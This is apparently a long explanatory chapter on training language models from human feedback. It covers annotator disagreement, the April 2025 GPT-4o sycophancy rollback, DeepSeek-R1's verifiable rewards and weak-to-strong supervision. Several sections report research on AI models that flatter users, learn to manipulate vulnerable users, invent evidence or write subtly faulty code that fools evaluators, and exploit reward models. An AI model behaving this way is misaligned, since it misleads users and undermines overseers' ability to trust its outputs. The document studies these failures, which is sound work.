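The mixed reply wins, although 60% of annotators prefer the secular one. This may be a good outcome, since nobody ranks the mixed reply last. But it depends on including the religious reply, which nobody ranks first. If annotators had compared only the secular and mixed replies, the secular one would have won. The choice of replies to show annotators can therefore determine what the model learns, even if every annotator answers honestly.

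They may also have a reason to answer dishonestly. If the 60% pretended to prefer the religious reply to the mixed one, the mixed reply's average would fall to 40%, the religious reply's would rise to 50%, and their favourite would win with 60%. They would need to know roughly how others would vote, so an organised group of users is more likely to manage this than contractors working separately.

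Because comparisons don't record how much people care, a Borda count can also harm a minority with more at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often. If mentioning the grant makes a reply one point less useful to 80% of users and 20 points more useful to the other 20%, it raises average usefulness by 3.2 points, but 80% of users still prefer replies without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the problem doesn't arise when differences between annotators affect all replies in the same way, because the learned scores then rank replies by average usefulness.

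### Experts can disagree about values too

Experts, like the public, may not share a single standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including potential harm, empathy and whether the reply made the limits of an AI clear. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples.

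Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the quality being rated. Researchers conventionally call values below 0.40 poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.223 to 0.556.

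Agreement was lowest on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 96% of those that a more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist explained that to score high, a reply had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted a reply that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

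Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greater on the most dangerous subjects. Ratings deviated from their average by 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, and by 0.46 points for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

These figures don't measure how reliably psychiatrists would compare replies. If one psychiatrist scored every reply two points lower than another, the intraclass correlation would be low even though both ranked the replies identically. Comparisons would remove that difference in strictness. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how consistently each would score the same reply. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur, and they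 don't claim that three psychiatrists trained in the US represent the profession.

### Training for more than one preference

One way to keep conflicting preferences is to train several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as the annotators. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call a set of reward models calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the weighted share of models that prefer one reply matches the share of annotators who do. For the grieving person, models with 60% of the weight would prefer the secular reply and models with 40% the religious one. Each reward model is then used to train a separate policy, so the majority's preference can't eliminate the minority's reply.

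Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time, training each new model on the errors that remain. On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the annotators' votes better than any single model could by picking one reply from each pair, and the gains levelled off at around six models. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because an ordinary reward model can also predict a 60% vote by assigning a 60% probability. Halpern and colleagues count only which reply each model ranks higher, since this largely determines what the policy learns.

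The method needs several annotators for each pair. Developers also have to train and store a separate policy for each reward model, then decide how to use the policies. They can show users several answers, let users choose a policy, or pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight. With random selection, a religious user may still get the secular reply, and asking again may produce a different answer.

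Personalised rewards are instead meant to reflect each user's preferences. This would suit the grieving person better, but there is little data on each person. Zhang and colleagues count a median of 19 comparisons per participant in PRISM. Personalised systems therefore rely on strong assumptions about how people resemble each other, or adjust only part of the model for each user. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can create echo chambers.

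An easier option is to detect disagreement without trying to satisfy everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply, using Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models detected the conflict between these aims without information about which one had guided each comparison. The researchers then ranked replies by the low end of each predicted range and tested the rankings on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 13% for the best model using the low end of the range. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This kind of caution helps avoid harm, but on questions of taste it could favour bland replies that nobody strongly dislikes.

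All these methods need data in which people's differences can show up. Zhang and colleagues found that PRISM often lacks such data because its replies, though they came from 21 models, tended to express similar values. They surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found that English replies from 21 models matched the values of only 41% of them. On average, a set of four ordinary replies from a model included at least one that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. After fine-tuning on comparisons between such replies, models favoured the intended values over the original model's in about 70–90% of tests, while training on the more uniform replies had little effect. The same GPT-4o judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment tests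 the choice of replies rather than what people think of the trained models.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, so collecting data on this scale in many more countries would be expensive.

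PLURAL covers 20 countries at lower cost by having language models write the comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues used the models to turn 2,000 people's answers to an international survey of values into about 500,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. Training on this data brought a model's answers closer to the target countries' values, reducing the error by up to 27.7%. But the survey respondents never saw the replies, so the preferences are partly the language models' predictions. Agarwal and colleagues also tested the trained models with people in India, Brazil and Japan, but asked them which reply was more typical of their country's values, which may not be the reply they would want themselves.

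### The case for one standard

Designers may also have good reasons not to reproduce the public's disagreements. Coyne argues that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak to users, because their reputation depends on it. A company that wants its chatbot to sound formal does not need the public's agreement. He also argues that it may be better for designers to make these decisions themselves, because somebody then remains responsible for the harm a model causes. A company that claims to follow its annotators' judgement while quietly controlling the outcome could shift the blame onto them.

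These arguments are weaker for political questions. Coyne favours giving a representative group authority over whether a model should say who won a disputed election or refuse to answer. He would ask people with relevant expertise about the correct dose of a medicine, and consult the community about whether song lyrics are offensive. He therefore recommends separate annotation processes for different kinds of question, though this costs more and leaves developers to decide what to do when the results conflict. Halpern and colleagues add that a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested issues than any mixture of opinions, but that it can still frame an issue in a biased way.

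For mental health, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before rating, so that developers can see which standard each score reflects. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to the approach that suits its callers. The developer of a general chatbot can't tell in advance whether a user is curious or in danger, so it still has to choose a default. It could require a disclosure in every reply about mental health that the reply comes from an AI, publish that rule and take responsibility for its effects. Training on the average of the three psychiatrists' scores would also set a policy, though none of them had recommended it.

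## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on user approval

Chatbot users rate replies when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and their clicks cost the developer almost nothing. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. It withdrew the new version within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

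### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its updates. After supervised fine-tuning, it uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

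The April update combined several changes, including the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs put the flattering one 0.6 points ahead. If the thumbs have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply leads by

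0.4(1 − w) − 0.6w = 0.4 − w

If one change raises w from zero to 0.15, the honest reply still scores higher, but three such changes raise w to 0.45, which is enough for the flattering reply to overtake it. OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven, because the company published neither the weights it actually used nor a test of the update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a case that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

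Before the release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on users' approval, the same kind of evidence as the new reward. A model that has learned to win that approval should do well in such a trial.

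OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities. In its second post, it promised to test for sycophancy, add an optional trial phase and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even if its metrics are good. However, long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, so training on it may discourage flattery that users come to regret, but not errors they never discover.

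### How a slight preference grows

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, the reward model learns this preference, and optimisation amplifies it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the preference in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the annotator's choice:

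P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also tended to prefer truthful replies.

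To see what a reward model learns from such choices, Sharma and colleagues tested the one Anthropic had used to train its Claude 2 assistant. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This probably overstates how much it favours agreement, because the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no details. A correction that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but the agreeing reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

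Crowd workers also usually chose the explained correction over the agreeing reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and were judging someone else's mistake.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes the problem worse. Suppose a user states a false belief and the reference model agrees with it in a share p of its replies. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing replies and m₀ the average over the others. Under the best policy for the RLHF objective, agreement changes by

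p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the same sum as in the formula for the best policy. Agreement therefore rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. If the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief, p is close to zero and there is little to amplify.

A preference of the size Sharma and colleagues measured can have a large effect. If 56% of annotators choose the agreeing reply over an otherwise equal correction, the agreeing reply scores higher by log(0.56/0.44), or 0.241. With β at 0.1, training then raises a model's rate of agreement from 30% to 83%. If 56% choose the correction instead, the rate falls to 4%.

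Stronger optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose that 30% of replies initially agree with the user and the rest correct them. Every correction scores 1.0. Of the agreeing replies, 99% score 0.8 and the other 1%, which are highly persuasive, score 2.0. Tuning with β at 1 lowers agreement to 26%, but the stronger optimisation with β at 0.1 raises it to 99%, nearly all of it from the rare persuasive replies.

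Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several new replies, stronger selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

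The effect on a whole model therefore depends on which prompts it receives. Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two kinds of sycophancy decreased, including repeating a user's mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

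*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy follows from the structure of comparisons, so no amount of preference data can remove it. But comparisons also reward truthfulness, and on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts the reward models favoured responses that corrected the user. More preference data would fail to remove sycophancy only where annotators prefer agreement.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. Setting λ to β log(m₁/m₀) exactly cancels the increase. In the 56% example, that penalty is 0.241. However, the developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know that the belief is false.

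### When users supply the ratings

Unlike a paid annotator comparing replies, a user who clicks thumbs-up usually wrote the message that the model answered. A user with a mistaken belief may rate a reply highly because it agrees with that belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' own ratings makes models more sycophantic than training on independent annotators' ratings, but they did not test this.

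Users also differ in how easily a model can gain their approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

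A developer would probably miss this manipulation in a trial that reports averages. If it raised approval among the vulnerable users from 50% to 100%, overall approval would rise by only one percentage point, and the developer would count that as an improvement. Real vulnerable users may be harder to identify than simulated ones, so the experiment shows that training on such feedback can produce manipulation, but not how often it does.

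### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Flattery appeals to people who want agreement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on approval also mislead people who are trying to be accurate and have no stake in the answer.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

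Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train models with 7 billion parameters. For question answering, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because the students also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

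| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs they accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted 24.1 percentage points more of the wrong answers, and their overall error rate was higher than the 50% expected from guessing. For programs, the increase was 18.3 points. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spending slightly longer testing the RLHF model's programs.

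Before RLHF, the question-answering model often argued badly for wrong answers, for example by defending A and then switching to B. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, it made up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

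Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs from these models than from those trained on the imperfect rewards. Reinforcement learning in itself therefore doesn't explain why people were misled. The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback, since no person supplied the training reward.

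### The argument from approval to deception

These results support a more general argument:

1. An approval signal measures what an evaluator believes about an output.
2. Belief and truth come apart where outputs are hard to check.
3. Optimisation finds whatever scores well, including outputs that the evaluator wrongly believes are good.

If all this is right, training on approval tends to produce misleading outputs, particularly on difficult tasks. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces persuasive errors in the same way as good answers.

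The first premise is hard to deny when a person supplies the signal, but people can also approve of statements they do not believe. A user may click thumbs-up on praise for her poem even though she suspects it is exaggerated. Automatic checks avoid this problem for tasks whose answers a program can verify.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers did worse on harder misconceptions, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators misjudged over 40% of answers even before the model was trained with RLHF. But random errors largely cancel out, so difficulty misleads training mainly when evaluators make the same errors, such as trusting a reply because it contains statistics.

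The third premise needs the most qualification, because an output can also win approval by being right. Preference training sharply improved InstructGPT's truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and Shapira and colleagues found that optimisation often favoured corrections. The effect of training on approval depends on whether it finds good answers or persuasive errors more easily. Training on correct answers showed that Wen and colleagues' models could have become more accurate, but training on approval mostly taught them to persuade. Larger models might find more correct answers but also write more convincing wrong ones.

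Unintended errors of this kind may also be hard to detect from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses this activity to spot flawed programs. It was almost perfect on programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its code, but did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF model.

### Can evaluators do better?

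Giving annotators more time may not protect users who read quickly. The task-specific reward model learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit, but the policy trained on it still misled evaluators who had three minutes. The experiment doesn't show whether evaluators with unlimited time would have caught the errors. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who did their own research online became more confident in an AI system's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

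**Better instructions.** When Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful replies into the text that Claude 2's reward model scored, the model chose less sycophantic replies, though its choices were still far from perfect. Clear instructions may not be enough for human evaluators, however. Wen and colleagues told theirs to judge only correctness, and paid them more for judging correctly.

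Experts know more, but they can still miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study of people supervising AI and concluded that the evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things that the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

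Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested how help from a model affected the accuracy of 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plans were safe. Without help, the majority answer of three raters was correct 62.5% of the time. One kind of help showed raters three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Another divided the task into parts and filled in the ones the model was confident about.

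| | Without help | Three possible answers (Claude Sonnet) | Divided task (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where that model alone was wrong | about 36% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Assistance hardly changed raters' overall accuracy, because they did better where the model was right but corrected far fewer of its errors. Raters weren't randomly assigned to the conditions, so differences between the groups may account for some of the change. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another of the three answers was correct, raters seldom chose the correct one. On a set of questions about lies, they did so only 11% of the time.

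Unassisted raters were still right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues could not find a practical rule that did so. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and raters, and the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two sources alone.

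Help that makes people consider several possibilities may work better than help that recommends an answer. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, showing people arguments for both answers improved their accuracy where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people choosing which legal provision applied to online content. When the AI was wrong, "evaluative" assistance, which generally weighs the options without recommending one, multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 11 compared with conventional explanations. If 30% of people were right with conventional explanations, about 82% would be right with evaluative assistance. The figure does not measure the gain over working alone.

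### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

Different studies use "sycophancy" for different behaviours. Sharma and colleagues measured whether assistants praised work more when the user liked it, gave in when challenged, followed a user's suggested answer, or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. All five assistants they tested were sycophantic to some degree. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers define sycophancy and criticises this work for not testing how people perceive it.

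Many studies of sycophancy count how often a model changes a correct answer after a user suggests a wrong one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this simple measure can mislead, because it depends both on how strongly the suggestion affects the model and on how strongly the model favoured its original answer.

Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and a wrong answer 0.25. The log of their ratio is 0.69, so a suggestion that shifts it by 1 toward the wrong answer changes the model's answer. A second model gives the same answers 0.95 and 0.02, a log ratio of 3.86. A suggestion could shift this log ratio by 3 without changing the answer, and the usual measure would count the second model as more resistant, although it moved three times as far.

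Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The pretrained models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Some of the effect came from merely naming an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" shifted models toward B at least half as much as a professor's claim that the answer was B.

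When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Models that had been through further training abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and 6–52% of those they held most firmly. If the user's reply named a wrong alternative, these models switched to it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

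Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because this behaviour had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Training on comparisons then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in the OLMo 2 family it grew at each stage. The models tested are older and much smaller than the leading assistants of 2026, and they answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so the rates may not apply to current products. The rates also varied widely between models. When the user named an alternative, the finished Qwen2.5 model changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, whereas OLMo 2 changed all of them.

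## DeepSeek-R1: rewards from checkable answers

Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate when rewarded for correct answers rather than for answers that people believed. For many problems in mathematics and programming, a computer can check whether an answer is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025 that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An interviewee in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) calls R1 "quite influential" among AI researchers.

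### Checking a number and checking a program

DeepSeek's long preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a mathematics problem from the training data. It takes n positive numbers a₁ … aₙ that add up to 17 and defines Sₙ as the smallest possible value of

√(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²)

Sₙ is a whole number for only one n, and the task is to find it. Each square root is the length of a sloping line that goes aₖ across and 2k − 1 up. Laid end to end, the lines reach a point 17 across and 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1), or n², up. The shortest route there is straight, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). If this equals a whole number m, then

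(m − n²)(m + n²) = 289

The two factors are different, and the only way to write 289 as a product of two different whole numbers is 1 × 289. That gives m = 145, n² = 144 and n = 12.

The check compares only the final answer with the reference answer, giving 1 for "12" and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as the derivation above, and a good solution with a mistake in its last line gets 0.

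Checking a solution to a programming problem takes more than one comparison. In an example from the same preprint, a program receives a word and a number k. It must count the stretches of the word in which every letter present appears exactly k times and neighbouring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. For "igigee" and k = 2, the answer is 3 ("igig", "ee" and the whole word). For "aaabbbccc" and k = 3, it is 6.

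A program that ignored the rule about neighbouring letters would get both examples right, but it would answer 3 instead of 2 for "aadd" with k = 2, so the tests have to include such cases. They also have to include long words, because a program that examined every stretch one by one would run out of time on a word of 100,000 letters, which contains about 5 billion stretches.

The contest websites don't publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs to generate new ones. It discarded tests that known correct solutions appeared to fail, then chose from the rest tests that known incorrect solutions failed. The check is automatic, but its quality depends on programs that earlier contestants submitted.

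### Sixteen attempts at every problem

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 Base, using no demonstrations. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. An answer earned two equally weighted rewards, one for being correct and one for putting the reasoning and the final answer in separate tags.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each answer against the others in its group:

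score = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all 16 answers have the right format, only correctness separates them:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's score is positive and less likely if it is negative. A rare success or failure has a large effect because it is far from the group's average. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem.

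PPO, the older algorithm, usually needs a second model, about the same size as the policy, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This prediction is difficult for long reasoning because the policy may later revise what it has written. The group average makes the second model unnecessary.

DeepSeek kept a KL penalty but set its coefficient to only 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero could therefore move far from its starting point. This would be risky in RLHF because a reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, but a check that the final answer is 12 works the same way whatever text comes before it. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute.

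The run lasted 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers. No annotator had to judge any of them.

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The AIME is a competition for high-school students, and 77.9% is well above the average competitor's score. Taking the most common of several answers raised R1-Zero's accuracy to 86.7%.

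Some of these problems could have been in the pretraining text. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but admits that this doesn't catch paraphrases. A test written after the text was collected is a better safeguard. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which DeepSeek lists as such a test.

The answers also grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning behaviour that nobody had taught the model. The training did not reward this behaviour directly, but the pretraining text contained a great deal of worked mathematics and code, which probably included examples of people correcting themselves. "Wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000, around when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

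### Where people remained, and where they came back

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no human solutions, and in that narrow sense Guo and colleagues are right that their method removes the need for human-labelled reasoning. But people had written much of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained the base model. Some web pages in that data also contained answers from OpenAI's models, and annotators' judgements had probably shaped those answers.

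People also determined what counted as success. The preprint lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, many of them from exams, contests and websites. People chose these sources, and most of the answers came from whoever wrote the questions. If the reference answer to the problem about Sₙ had been wrongly given as 13, training would have rewarded mistakes that led to 13.

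R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one answer. To make the final product, R1, DeepSeek brought annotators back. They rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of these examples and then continued in stages:

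| Version | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on the rewritten examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1, with an added reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3, with preference rewards near the end | 79.8% | 87.6% |

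AlpacaEval gives a model general requests and measures how often a language model acting as judge prefers its replies. R1-Zero scored poorly on it, despite doing well in mathematics. The largest gain came in the last stage of R1's training, which added separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

For the helpfulness rewards, DeepSeek used its own model V3, rather than people, to choose the better reply in each pair, although V3 had itself been through tuning. V3 compared each pair four times, and DeepSeek trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs with a clear result. DeepSeek also kept the chosen and rejected replies similar in length so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour longer ones.

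DeepSeek used these preference rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In a longer run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. This is the same overoptimisation that Stiennon and colleagues saw in summaries. For tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek used human annotation for fine-tuning data and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

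### Does human judgement set a ceiling?

Guo and colleagues argue that a model trained to copy human reasoning can't do better than its examples, and that people's written solutions often leave out checking and reconsidering. The best-known support for the first claim comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. A similar network that DeepMind trained to imitate experts predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

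David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton extended the argument from examples to judgements in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. If a rater judges a model's plan before anyone has tried it, the model can't learn a plan that would work better than the rater expects, because the rater marks it down. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from consequences in the world instead, such as an exam result or a measured change in someone's health.

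A model trained to copy people is limited to the quality of what they write, but one trained on their judgements can do much better, as long as people can recognise the improvement. The preference-trained summaries of 2020, for example, beat the posters' own about 70% of the time.

Even a model that copies labels can become more accurate than the people who supplied them. If annotators give the right label 70% of the time and their errors are random, a model that learns these proportions and always outputs its most probable label is right every time. Shared errors, such as some of those in ImageNet's labels, don't average out.

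In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a harder case, in which a person supervises a system more capable than they are. They used a small model in place of the person and fine-tuned a large model on the small model's faulty labels. They then measured how much of the gap the large model closed between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the large model reaches when trained on correct labels. For example, if the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 80% with correct labels, a large model that scores 70% with the faulty labels has closed half of the gap.

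With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap on standard language tasks. It already had much of the relevant knowledge, and the weak labels were often enough to show which task to apply it to. Models usually closed only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, which would be 62% with the same invented figures. This prediction task is reward modelling, which RLHF depends on, so the results are less encouraging for preference-based tuning than for standard language tasks. Small models may also make different errors from people.

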